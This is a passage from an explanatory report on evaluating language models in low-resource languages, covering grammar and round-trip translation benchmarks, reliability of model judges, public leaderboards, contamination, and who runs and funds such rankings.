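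Accuracy and the coefficient give nearly the same information on a balanced set like this one, where 65% correct corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.30 and 50% to zero. The coefficient is more useful when the set is unbalanced. In ordinary edited text, perhaps 10 sentences in 100 contain an error, so a model that accepted every sentence would be right 90% of the time, but its coefficient would be 0 because it never detects an error.

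#### Why the best score is only 0.36

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had the highest average coefficient, 0.36, which corresponds to judging about 68% of sentences correctly. The median model scored −0.02, and 29 of the 53 did no better than chance even in their best configuration. Models missed errors more often than they raised false alarms, and on average they flagged 44% of the faulty sentences.

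These scores are low largely because the team kept only sentences that models got wrong. The median score was 0.19 on sentences that two of the five models had got wrong, 0.00 on those that three had got wrong, and −0.35 on those that four or five had got wrong. A negative score means a model did worse than a coin toss, which happens when it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the models used to select the sentences.

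Burkert and colleagues also tested five models on 541 easier sentences by the same linguists, each of which at most one of the five had gotten wrong.

| Model | MCC on the easier sentences | MCC on M-GATE's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | 0.68 | −0.16 |

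The second set leaves out every sentence that fooled two or more models, which makes it easier, so Burkert and colleagues are not quite right to describe it as typical errors that nobody had selected for difficulty. But the linguists had written all of the sentences as traps, which makes them harder than ordinary text. The scores of 0.68 to 0.94 therefore show that these models can detect many grammatical errors, but they are a rough guide to how the models would do on a student's essay or an office email. The benchmark also has no human scores, so we can't tell from it how far the models are from an educated native speaker.

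The choice of the five models also affects comparisons between companies. The team rescored every model on only the sentences that would have qualified without a given company's model. Meta's models gained 0.11 more than other companies' models, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 more. Google's gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01. The test is therefore harder on Meta, DeepSeek and xAI than on Google and OpenAI, which have more of the leading models.

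*BLiMPPI* (2026), a grammar benchmark for 33 languages, argues that researchers should also report the score of a basic program that only counts short sequences of words, because without this baseline readers may overestimate what models have learned. In some M-GATE languages, the faulty sentences are much shorter than the correct ones, so a baseline that labels the shorter half of the sentences faulty would classify 76 of 100 correctly in Fijian and 90 in Kinyarwanda. Both scores are higher than the best model's average of 68%. Burkert and colleagues checked nine models in the four languages with the strongest pattern and found no sign that the models relied on length. Models process each sentence separately, so they have little chance to detect the pattern, but a future model trained on these sentences and their answers could learn it.

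#### How small a difference counts

Averaged over all 30 languages, a model's coefficient has a margin of error of about 0.03 to 0.04, and Burkert and colleagues advise against ranking models that differ by less than 0.05. For a single language, with 100 sentences, the margin is about 10 points of accuracy, or 0.2 on the coefficient. tcworld reports that GPT-5.5 scored below chance (50%) on Fijian grammar and that Meta's Muse Spark scored 23%. A score a few points below 50% could easily be luck, but 23% is too low to be luck and probably means that Muse Spark makes the same mistakes as the five models that selected the sentences.

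Scores also depend on a model's settings. When a model was run three times in one language at the usual settings, its best and worst accuracy differed by a median of 22 points, about double what chance would produce. The team therefore reports results with each model set to always pick its most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness. Turning on reasoning mode improved most models' grammar scores, but xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 0.20 to nearly zero. A buyer who uses different settings from those tested may therefore get a different result.

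### Round-trip translation

M-GATE's translation task has no answer key. The usual way to score a translation is to count how many words or characters it shares with a human translation of the same text. This method penalizes good translations that use different wording and requires a human translation in every language. Another approach is to have a language model grade the translation, but the grader has to be at least as competent in Fijian or Dzongkha as the model it is grading.

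Burkert and colleagues avoid both problems with round-trip translation. The model translates an English sentence into another language, such as Fijian. In a separate request that doesn't include the original, it translates the Fijian back into English. Three other models then compare the two English sentences. They aren't given the Fijian, so they don't need competence in the language.

The 100 English sentences contain things that often get lost in translation, such as idioms, hints, and words with several meanings. The team removed sentences that had become too easy and looked for harder ones. The best models no longer had much trouble with dates, numbers and most idioms. They struggled most reliably with keeping track of who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" would come back as "the concerns were dismissed", which omits who dismissed them.

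Each judge gives a score from 1 (the meaning is absent) to 5 (the meaning is intact). The judges follow a written note on what meaning must be kept, and they don't deduct points for different wording, so "It's raining heavily" gets 5 for "It's raining cats and dogs". One sample sentence hints that someone lied while denying that it is an accusation. A result that keeps the denial but loses the hint gets 3. The team averages the three scores, then subtracts 1 and divides by 4 to convert the average to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, scores of 5, 4 and 4 average 4.33, which gives a final score of 0.83.

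The main ranking uses only the 50 hardest sentences. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, scored 0.82, and the worst, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, scored 0.40. Those 50 sentences were chosen based on the results of four strong models, so those four may look slightly worse than they should.

#### How well the judges agree with people

The judges are small, cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To check them, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips, covering 12 languages, without seeing the judges' scores. The average of the three judges correlated with the average of the three linguists at 0.78. Pairs of linguists correlated at 0.71 on average, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because averaging three people's scores removes some of their individual differences. Agreement between the judges and linguists was about the same for languages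 with little text as for those with a lot, as one would expect when the judges read only English.

The correlation of 0.78 may overstate how well graders agree in everyday use of the benchmark. Most translations score near the top, but the sample contained equal numbers of bad, mediocre and good ones, and graders agree more easily when quality varies this widely. Burkert and colleagues consider the balanced sample the stricter test because it covers the whole scale, but the correlation is probably lower among good translations, where the leading models compete.

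A judge might also favor text from its own company's models. The team compared each judge's score with the average of the other two judges' scores for the same translation, and found that judges scored their own company's models about 0.03 points higher on the five-point scale. This shifts the final average by about 0.01 points, far too little to change the ranking of models that are not already tied.

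#### The objection to round trips

The linguist Harold Somers raised the classic objection in 2005 that a poor translation can come back as good English, and a good one as poor English. Suppose a model translates "The bank was steep" into Spanish as *El banco era empinado*. *Banco* means a financial bank or a bench, so the sentence would puzzle a Spanish reader. But when the model translates it back, *banco* becomes "bank", and the judges see a perfect match. A model could also leave a difficult English word untranslated and keep it when translating back.

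Burkert and colleagues concede that this can happen but cite evidence that it doesn't happen enough to spoil the results. A 2010 study by Aiken and Park found that round-trip scores correlate with people's ratings of the one-way translation. The more recent paper introducing LiT, another round-trip benchmark, reports that LiT scores agreed strongly with people's preferences among chatbots. That comparison covered only six model configurations, and the preferences were for models in general, so it is weak evidence about a single language such as Fijian.

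RWS's check does not answer the objection, because the linguists saw only the English, as the judges did. They confirmed that the judges compare English sentences well, but not that the intermediate Fijian translations were good. The benchmark would be more convincing if speakers of several low-resource languages read a sample of the intermediate translations and marked the errors that translating back into English had hidden. The team has stored all the translations, so this would require no new testing of models.

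The method also can't separate errors in understanding Fijian from errors in writing it, since the same model does both steps. Writing errors matter much more to a user who needs to send a message in Fijian.

### Judges that read the language itself

Judges are less reliable in languages they know poorly. Arabov and Khaybullina tested this for Bashkir. They trained six models further on Bashkir text and had them write short passages. Three small language models, trained mainly on Russian and English, graded the passages from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of the language. Three native speakers graded 100 of the passages on the same scales. The table gives the average scores for two of the three criteria.

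| Model | Grammar, LLM judges | Grammar, native speakers | Language, LLM judges | Language, native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

Across all three criteria, the judges' average scores ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, while the native speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. A developer relying on the judges would conclude that the models differ little, but the native speakers found some much better than others.

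The judges also reversed the native speakers' ranking on correctness of language. They gave the highest score to GPT-2 base, a small model originally trained on English, which the native speakers ranked fifth of six. They scored YandexGPT, which the native speakers ranked first by a wide margin, 0.1 points lower. That gap could be chance, but it is a more serious failure that the judges found almost no difference between two models that the native speakers rated 1.5 points apart. The correlation between judges and speakers was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for language, and the last is too weak to distinguish from zero.

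Asking the judges to choose between two passages instead of scoring each one didn't solve the problem. Mistral-7B won 53% of its comparisons and YandexGPT won 44%, although speakers clearly preferred YandexGPT. All the other comparisons were ties, so this is weak evidence that the judges reversed the speakers' ranking. Arabov and Khaybullina suspect that the judges favored longer passages, but they did not test this.

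The study is small, with 9 to 23 passages per model in the native speakers' sample, and the models it used as judges are far weaker than the best current ones. A stronger judge would probably do better in Bashkir, but how much better is unknown. The native speakers agreed with one another reasonably well, so the task was not hopelessly subjective. A team that wants to use a model as a judge can run the same check on 100 or so answers in its own language. If the judge and the speakers disagree about which models are best, the team needs people to do the grading.

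### The language of the prompt and the answer

A tester can give instructions in the language of the test or in English. M-GATE uses English because many companies write their instructions in English even when their users write in other languages, and because software can then read the answers more easily. When the team asked for an English yes or no but wrote the request in the language of the test, software more often failed to interpret the answer. But a test with English instructions may overstate how well a model serves someone who writes only in Fijian.

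The effect of the prompt's language is hard to measure on a small test. In the Bashkir classification task, without any solved examples, YandexGPT got 60% right with instructions in Bashkir, 66% in Russian and 68% in English. With 100 articles, the margin of error on each score is about 9 points, so the 8-point gap between Bashkir and English may be chance. The other two models scored between 48% and 53% in every prompt language, no better than guessing. A team can run the prompts in each language on the same questions and publish all the results, which also shows users which language to prompt in.

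Models sometimes answer in the wrong language, and the scoring rule determines how many points they lose for it. In the Kazakh and Mongolian study, Beibitkhan gave up to 2 points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness. An answer in the wrong language got zero for fluency but could still earn the other 4 points. A complete and accurate answer in Kyrgyz to a Kazakh question could therefore score 67%, even though a Kazakh speaker may not fully understand it. A stricter rule would give it zero. Under either rule, readers need to know how often models answered in the wrong language, because correct answers in the wrong language need a different remedy from incorrect answers.

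Mixed-language answers are harder to score. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) measured how much Google's Gemini mixed other languages into text in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, and Fongbe, which is spoken mainly in Benin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rate for Fongbe was 0.91 when the model wrote dialogue and 0.09 when it wrote under tight constraints. For Hausa, the rates were 0.49 and 0.03. A test that used only one type of task would be misleading for either language. Some mixing is also normal in conversation, as with Taglish in the Philippines, so penalizing every foreign word would lower the scores of answers that many speakers would find natural. Test makers need to ask speakers which mixtures are acceptable before they write the scoring rule.

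### Comparing scores across languages

A score in one language can't be compared with a score in another unless the questions are the same. Nearly all models did no better than chance on M-GATE's Polish sentences, while most did better than chance on the Kinyarwanda ones. Models are very unlikely to know Kinyarwanda better, since Common Crawl has about 700 times as many pages in Polish. The linguists found harder test cases in Polish. Burkert and colleagues say that grammar scores are valid for comparing models within a language or for tracking one language over time.

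Scores from two tests in the same language are not directly comparable. OpenAI's o1 answered 88% of the translated MMLU questions in Hindi correctly, while the newer GPT-5 scored about 45% on the Hindi part of IndQA. IndQA's questions are harder by design and its grading rules are different, so the lower score does not mean that models got worse at Hindi.

M-GATE's translation scores can be compared across languages because every language starts from the same 100 English sentences and the judges always read English. The comparison shows how much meaning a user would lose in each language, whatever the cause.

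Knowledge tests can use the same approach. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, uses 500 MMLU questions that professionals translated into each language. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the questions and rescored all the models on each one, so an unusually easy sample would raise every model's score.

Even when a benchmark uses the same questions in every language, bad translations can lower every model's score in one of them. Researchers can estimate the effect by having educated speakers of that language answer a sample of the questions and comparing their scores with those of English speakers who have similar schooling.

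## Public leaderboards and how they are kept honest

The people who run a public leaderboard decide which models to test, which tests to include and how to combine the results, and each decision can change which model comes first.

### Building a ranking

The AI Language Proficiency Monitor is a leaderboard meant to rank models in as many languages as possible. Staff at Germany's development ministry, the German development agency GIZ and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence built it (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025, *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor*). Its website is now called *languagebench*.

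The Monitor gives each model up to seven scores per language. Three are for translating out of the language, translating into it, and sorting sentences by topic. These tasks cover about 200 languages and use human translations. The other four scores come from translated English tests of general knowledge (MMLU), science, common misconceptions and school mathematics. The team collected existing translations of these tests, preferring human ones, and used Google Translate to fill gaps among the 100 most spoken languages. Software alone translated the MMLU questions into 61 languages and the mathematics problems into 73.

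A leaderboard that uses machine-translated tests inherits their faults. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) warn that noise, lost structure and uneven quality weaken confidence in such tests. They examined EU20, five English tests machine-translated into 20 European languages. The Monitor uses some of the same translations.

#### Averaging the tasks

Translation scores usually run much lower than the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test. The Monitor therefore rescales each task before averaging, using min-max normalization:

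rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

It then averages the rescaled scores. Pomerenke and colleagues don't specify which minimum and maximum they use. If these are the lowest and highest scores in the table, adding a weak model can reorder the strong ones, as in this invented example.

| Model | Translation | Mathematics | Average with A, B and C | Average after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
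| A | 50 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B | 42 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| D | 30 | 40 | – | 0.00 |

B leads at first because its 10-point advantage over A in mathematics is large relative to the range of scores. Model D widens that range, so the same advantage counts for less and A takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Fixed limits, such as 0 and 100, would prevent this, but then the task with the widest spread of scores would have the most influence on the ranking.

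A bigger problem is that the Monitor asks each model only 10 questions per task in each language, to save computing costs. For a model that gets 80% right, the margin of error on 10 questions is about 25 points either way. Averaging seven tasks reduces it to roughly 9 points, which is still too large to rank the leading models in Hausa or Khmer.

The ranking over all languages uses many more answers, but they may not be independent, because the tests contain the same questions in every language. If the Monitor also draws the same 10 each time, a model's overall mathematics score depends on 10 problems, asked in many translations. Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* reports a warning from researchers at Cohere and Google that many multilingual evaluations are also small, with fewer than 500 prompts per language, and rarely test whether differences are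 statistically significant.

#### Choosing models and updating results

The Monitor uses OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, to find popular models and run its tests. As of April 2026, its list, published as *evals for every language models*, has 36 language models plus Google Translate. The language models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, and 13 of them are open-weight. All come from large developers. None was built by a local group for one language, although such groups can ask the team to add their models.

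Pomerenke and colleagues describe a system that looks for new models and tests them every day, but the results seem to arrive less often. In the March 2026 file history of *languagebench*, which GIZ's Fair Forward program hosts, the results file had not changed for about five months, and its last change was labeled "use old results". The team also keeps results in a separate dataset, which Fair Forward had last updated 25 days before a mid-2026 copy of its page was saved. Anyone using the table to choose a model should check the date of the results.

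The team asked four people, one each from a large company, a small business, the public sector and a charity, to compare the Monitor with other leaderboards. They liked its simplicity and its attention to languages outside Europe. They criticized its reliance on academic tests, because a good score on those doesn't necessarily mean a product will work well in the language.

### Regional leaderboards

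Regional leaderboards cover fewer languages and can test each one in more ways. AfroBench covers 64 African languages with 15 tasks and 22 datasets, according to its project page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?* Nine of the datasets cover language understanding, six cover writing tasks such as translation, six cover knowledge and question answering, and one covers mathematics.

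AfroBench's developers built it because earlier comparisons had tested African languages on only a few tasks. *AfroBench* (2023) gives the example of Megaverse, a multilingual evaluation that used none of the African-language material in the reading test Belebele, although Belebele covers more than 29 African languages. AfroBench's published results cover models up to about August 2024, so they show which languages models handled poorly then but are of little use for judging today's models.

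EuroEval, a European project, makes it easier to keep results current by distributing its software freely. Anyone can test a model with one command, on all tasks or on a single task or language. A developer in Denmark can therefore test a new model in Danish without waiting for the people who run the leaderboard. An older table, described in TU Dresden's *OpenGPT-X team publishes its European LLM Leaderboard* (2024), compared only models with about 7 billion parameters. It could help someone choose a small model, but not decide whether that model was good enough compared with a large commercial one.

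In Southeast Asia, the national program AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM, a leaderboard that includes the Filipino tests from Batayan. *DeepSEA* (2026), which introduces a human-translated test for 12 of the region's languages, argues that existing benchmarks there cover too few languages or too few kinds of task.

Leaderboard operators also exclude models for practical reasons. Stanford CRFM, a research center that runs an Arabic leaderboard, turned off written-out reasoning wherever it could and left out models that always reason. This makes the comparison more uniform, but an Arabic speaker who wants the best available model may not find it on the leaderboard.

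### What a ranking for one language reveals

General rankings usually combine many languages or test mainly English, so a model that is unusually good or bad in one language can go unnoticed. An Armenian leaderboard from April 2026 shows how much rankings can change in a single language. Metric AI Lab's *ArmBench-LLM 1.0* (2026) tests models on Armenian university exams, translated questions from a harder version of MMLU, and tasks such as summarizing, translating, correcting grammar and restoring missing spaces between words. The table gives some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost of running each model on the tests.

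| Model | Average score | Cost of the test run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0.635 | $3.28 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.617 | $160.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.607 | $16.49 |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0.604 | $2.71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba, open-weight) | 0.577 | Run on the lab's own machines |

Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap and fast model, came first, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which is larger, costs more and usually ranks higher on general leaderboards. Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion parameters, beat open-weight models with more than 600 billion, such as GLM-5 and Mistral Large. The Qwen model can run on one graphics processor, so an Armenian school or newspaper could use it without sending text to a foreign company. A buyer who relied on a general ranking would probably have paid more for a worse result in Armenian. The Monitor's April list would not have helped either, because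 it included Gemini 3 Pro but not Gemini 3 Flash.

Metric AI Lab concludes that a model that is better globally is not always better in Armenian. The results support this, but they don't show that the language is the reason. The tests include tasks that general leaderboards lack, such as restoring spaces, and Flash might also beat Pro on those in English. Pro scored highest on Armenian history, so its lower average may reflect the choice of tasks as much as its command of Armenian. Running the same tasks in English would separate the two explanations. The lab also gave every model the same simple prompt, which it says probably lowered the scores of small models.

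The Armenian table is also missing some leading models. The lab left out Claude 4.5 and 4.6 because their answers were unreliable during testing. Grok 4.20 had similar trouble when the lab reached it through OpenRouter, but not on Grok's own website. An outsider can't tell whether a missing or low-scoring model is bad at Armenian or had a technical fault, and the two problems would need different fixes.

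Rankings for a single language can also mislead because chance affects them more. According to tcworld, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest of 70 models on M-GATE's Fijian grammar sentences, although its overall grammar scores are unremarkable. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so the highest of the 70 probably reflects some luck. A Fijian publisher should try the top few models on its own texts before choosing one.

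Regional averages are steadier and can reveal a pattern that a global average hides. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared three popular models on identifying languages, sorting texts by topic, answering questions about a passage and translating. African languages had the lowest average of any region for all three models, and the individual tasks showed the same trend.

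### Rewarding work on neglected languages

On an ordinary leaderboard, a developer gains as much from a small improvement in English as from the same improvement in any other language, and the English one is often easier to make. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) proposed instead ranking each submission by how much it raises a weighted average over the world's languages.

The first step is to calculate a utility for each language, u, which is the best system's score divided by the highest possible score. A language with no test has a utility of zero. Each language also gets a weight that depends on its number of speakers, n:

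weight of a language = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

global average = sum over all languages of (weight × u)

The exponent τ (tau) sets how much the number of speakers matters. If τ is 1, each speaker counts equally, and if τ is 0, each language counts equally. GlobalBench uses 0.4 as a compromise.

Suppose there are only three languages. A has 100 million speakers and a best score of 90%, B has 10 million speakers and a best score of 60%, and C has 1 million speakers and no test. With τ at 0.4, their weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. With τ at 1, they are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The table compares three possible submissions.

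| Submission | Gain with τ = 0.4 | Gain with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A better system raises A from 90% to 92% | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| A better system raises B from 60% to 75% | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| A first test for C, on which an existing system scores 50% | 0.051 | 0.005 |

When τ is 0.4, the new test for C ranks first and the improvement in A ranks last. When τ is 1, the order is reversed. Choosing τ is therefore a judgment about fairness that data cannot settle.

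GlobalBench credits new tests because no one can work on a gap that nobody has measured. But running an existing system on a new test doesn't immediately help people who speak the language, because the system itself hasn't improved. The global average can rise because of better models, more tests or both, so a rise alone is not evidence that models have improved. The rule also gives contributors a reason to submit easy tests, since an existing system will score higher on those.

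On the task of finding names of people, places and organizations in text, the systems submitted by 2023 had a global average of 0.449 when languages were weighted by number of speakers. But the average was 0.007 when each of 6,671 languages counted equally, because most languages had no test or no submitted system. Song and colleagues also report a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for this task. This measure of inequality is 0 when every language has the same score and close to 1 when only one language scores above 0.

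### Contamination and saturation

Contamination can reorder a ranking. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 test questions without having seen them, but its training text included 20 of the 100 with their answers. If it memorized those 20, it will get about 68 right, because it would otherwise have missed about 8 of them. Eight points can be the difference between first place and tenth. Newer models are more likely to be contaminated because their developers collected training text after the test was published.

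A translated test can be partly contaminated before anyone publishes the translation. MMLU's English questions have been online since 2020, and a model that memorized a question and its answer in English may be able to use that knowledge when the same question appears in Kazakh.

For a very small language, the test may be a large part of the text online. A test of 14,000 questions averaging 70 words each contains about a million words, a fifth of the 5 million that mark the upper limit of the "extreme-low-resource" tier. A developer collecting every available page in such a language would probably collect the test too.

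Researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterward. One method compares how well a model predicts the questions in their published order and in shuffled orders, since a model that never saw the file should do about equally well on both. Another compares scores on public questions with scores on similar questions that the test makers withheld, as the Greek exam team did. But contamination can't be undone, as Burkert and colleagues point out, and the risk grows as a test ages.

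A benchmark can saturate even if its questions never leak. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences between their scores come mostly from chance and errors in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 96%, and any model that scores higher may be repeating the test's mistakes.

Leaderboards that rescale scores can exaggerate small differences between models on saturated tasks. On the science questions in the Urdu exam test, five leading models scored between 96.2% and 97.8%. Min-max normalization over those five would turn the lowest score into 0 and the highest into 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 96.3%, would get 0.06, and this 1.5-point gap from the top model would hurt its rank when scores are averaged across tasks. A leaderboard should drop a task once the leading models are this close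 together, or at least stop rescaling it.

Replacing the questions helps with both problems. Inception's *Driving equitable AI access for underrepresented languages with the 3C3H Leaderboards Initiative* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the company, which develops language models, provides computing and technical help to communities that want a public leaderboard. In return, the communities write new questions every three to six months. The first of these leaderboards covers Moroccan Arabic.

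Replacing a leaderboard's questions makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If a model scored 70% on the spring questions and its successor scores 76% on the autumn ones, the improvement may only reflect easier questions. Running some older models on the new questions as well solves this, but companies withdraw old models, and a small community may not be able to afford the extra tests.

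### Public and private questions

A leaderboard's operators can publish the questions or keep them private. The Monitor uses public questions, so anyone can rerun its tests, look for bad translations or test a new model with them. The Icelandic reviewers found the turkey error, and the item that repeats the word for "gases" 399 times, because they could read the questions. If those tests had been private, the mistakes would have kept lowering scores without anyone outside knowing why.

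Public questions are also easy to train on, deliberately or by accident. Pomerenke and colleagues tell OpenRouter to use only providers that aren't allowed to train on what users send, and they call this crucial for avoiding contamination. Developers can still train on the Monitor's questions, however, because they are already on the web.

M-GATE's questions are private, and its website shows only the scores and a few examples that are not in the test. This protects the grammar sentences, which took linguists a lot of work to write and would quickly lose their value if developers trained on them. But outsiders have to trust that the reference answers are right. For a language such as Guarani, where Burkert and colleagues say speakers may dispute some judgments, readers can't check whether a model lost points for a real mistake or for following a different variety.

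Even private questions have to be sent to a company's servers when operators test a commercial model, and the operators depend on the company's promise not to keep them or train on them. Burkert and colleagues cite proposals for such guarantees and for encrypting the published files so that web crawlers can't read them. Encryption prevents accidental contamination, but a developer who wanted to cheat could decrypt the files like anyone else.

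Combining public and private questions, as the Greek exam team does, works better than using either alone. A team with private questions could let two or three outside speakers of the language read them under a confidentiality agreement, and could publish each set after retiring it. Other researchers could then check past results, even if they can't check the current ones.

### Who runs the tables

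Most people who run leaderboards have something to gain from them. Universities get publications but usually have little stake in a particular result. Germany's development ministry pays for projects in countries whose languages the Monitor covers, and Pomerenke and colleagues want donors to use the table to see where such help is most urgent. Low scores for African languages would support the ministry's work, but several other groups have also found low scores, so the Monitor is unlikely to be biased in this way.

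Some groups build models for the languages they test. AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM and develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. Lelapa AI, a South African company that helped develop AfroBench, sells speech and translation software for African languages. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026), the company reports AfroBench's finding that specialized models can outperform large general ones in low-resource languages, and presents its own small model as an answer to the problem. The finding may well be right, since it fits results from Greek and Slovene. But the comparison depends heavily on which large models it includes, and the ones in AfroBench are now old.

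Language-service companies have a commercial interest in showing that models fail outside English. RWS, the company behind M-GATE, says in tcworld that strength in one language rarely carries over to the next, which would be a reason to pay linguists for checks in every language. M-GATE's design exaggerates that pattern, because small tests make rankings vary between languages even when the models' abilities don't. But RWS's researchers also published the finding that the best models do well on easier grammar sentences, which is the result that most weakens the company's case.

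LILT, another translation company, publishes several leaderboards in *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance*. One covers coding tasks that native speakers wrote in 10 languages. Twelve models attempted each of 324 tasks five times, and Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.7%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 67.3%. LILT shows the uncertainty around each score, which many academic leaderboards don't. It also breaks the results down by language, but each language has only 30 to 34 tasks. For a score of 70% on 30 tasks, the margin of error is about 16 points. Repeating the tasks five times reduces it only slightly if a model usually gets the same result on every attempt at a task.

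LILT compared two versions of GAIA, a test in which an AI assistant has to look things up and use tools. One was an existing machine translation, and the other was LILT's own version, which bilingual annotators had corrected and adapted. Across five languages, models scored an average of 20.7 points higher on LILT's version. LILT attributes the whole difference to translation errors in the older version, but some of it may come from the adaptation, which could have made tasks easier as well as clearer. The difference in the small Latvian experiment was only 3 points, though mistranslation probably does more damage to a long task with one exact answer than to a multiple-choice question. The result also supports LILT's business, since its sales page, *Multilingual Benchmarks*, offers to design tests of this kind for research teams. An independent group could check the result by having other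 translators correct the same questions.

Model developers also publish benchmark results for their own models. OpenAI's results on the professionally translated MMLU compare only OpenAI models, and the company chose the test, the languages and the settings. It also released the translations, which allowed others to run the same questions on other models and helps make its own figures credible.

Such tables may become more common. Voluntary commitments for leading AI developers at a February 2026 summit in New Delhi included running multilingual evaluations of their models, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All*. A developer could meet this commitment with a saturated test in a dozen widely spoken languages, and the resulting table would look reassuring while leaving out Fijian, Tigrinya and most of the other languages where models are weakest.

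## From a published score to a better model

Suppose a team publishes a test showing that chatbots translate badly into Oshikwanyama, a language of northern Namibia and southern Angola. For the score to lead to a better model, a developer or funder has to notice it and decide to act. Somebody then has to collect text in the language, train a model on it, and confirm with a new measurement that the model improved. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of completing all four would be 24%.

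### What benchmark builders expect

The example is close to a real project. Oshikwanyama and Oshindonga are the two written standards of Oshiwambo, a group of closely related dialects with more than a million speakers. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned test of 600 English items, each with a human translation into both standards. Küpers expects that any team could use the test to measure its progress from a known starting point, and that companies would come under pressure over their choice of languages, which they rarely explain. He also expects that researchers could build on the test for other Namibian languages, such as Otjiherero and Khoekhoegowab, and that communities elsewhere could copy the method.

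The argument about pressure is the most important one for commercial models, but it is stronger for some companies than for others. Küpers checked the public language lists of Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator in 2026, and none of them offers Oshiwambo. Those companies can already see the gap, so a lack of information is probably not what stops them. Chatbots such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, however, will write something that resembles Oshiwambo when asked, and no benchmark has measured how good it is, so their developers may not know how badly the models do. Küpers plans to run the leading commercial models through the test himself, so a company can't avoid a bad score by declining to take part.

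Safaya, Kurtuluş and colleagues (2022) argue in *MUKAYESE* that Turkish is under-researched rather than under-resourced, since it has plenty of text but few people working on it. They expect an organized benchmark (a dataset, a scoring rule and some baseline results) to bring in more contributors, because researchers could then work on Turkish without first becoming experts in it.

Results from the team that built the benchmark show how far Turkish had fallen behind. On one test of finding names in text, their system scored 96.5 out of 100, compared with 93.4 for the best earlier system and an expected human score of 98 to 99. They used methods that researchers already used for other languages, which is good evidence that little effort had gone into Turkish. Because the same team built the benchmark and produced the gains, the results are not evidence that the benchmark drew other people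 in.

Both arguments depend on the assumption that a higher score means progress. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, asks what the progress is towards. The usual defense of a benchmark, which he says researchers mostly leave unstated, is that the task requires abilities that competent speakers use, so a model that improves at the task is closer to competent use of language. This works only if the items represent the task well, the task requires those abilities, and what the model learns carries over to other tasks that require them. In one of his examples, a model must judge whether statements about pictures are true, and all the true statements happen to mention giraffes. A model could do well by looking for the word "giraffe" and ignoring the pictures.

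Schlangen was writing about the practice, normal in 2020, of training a model on one part of a benchmark and testing it on another. He compares this to a school that prepares students specifically for its tests, which undermines the value of the tests. Developers now train chatbots for general use and test them afterward, so the objection applies less directly unless a developer sets out to raise a particular score. A Filipino score might go up because the model understands more Filipino, or because it has had more practice with four-option questions in Filipino. A second test of a different kind would help to show which.

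### Getting a developer to act

A developer who sees a low score needs a reason to spend money on raising it, and a language with a million speakers is a small market for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The commercial reason is much stronger in India. When Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, it described India as the second-largest market for its Claude.ai chatbot and reported on its work in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Anthropic had begun that work about six months earlier by trying to collect better and more representative training data. It said that its models had improved as a result, but gave no figures.

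In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was building evaluations of locally relevant tasks in areas such as agriculture and law. Its partners are Karya, an Indian organization that employs people to produce language data, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. Anthropic planned to publish the evaluations but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. So the data work came before the public test, the reverse of the order benchmark builders hope for.

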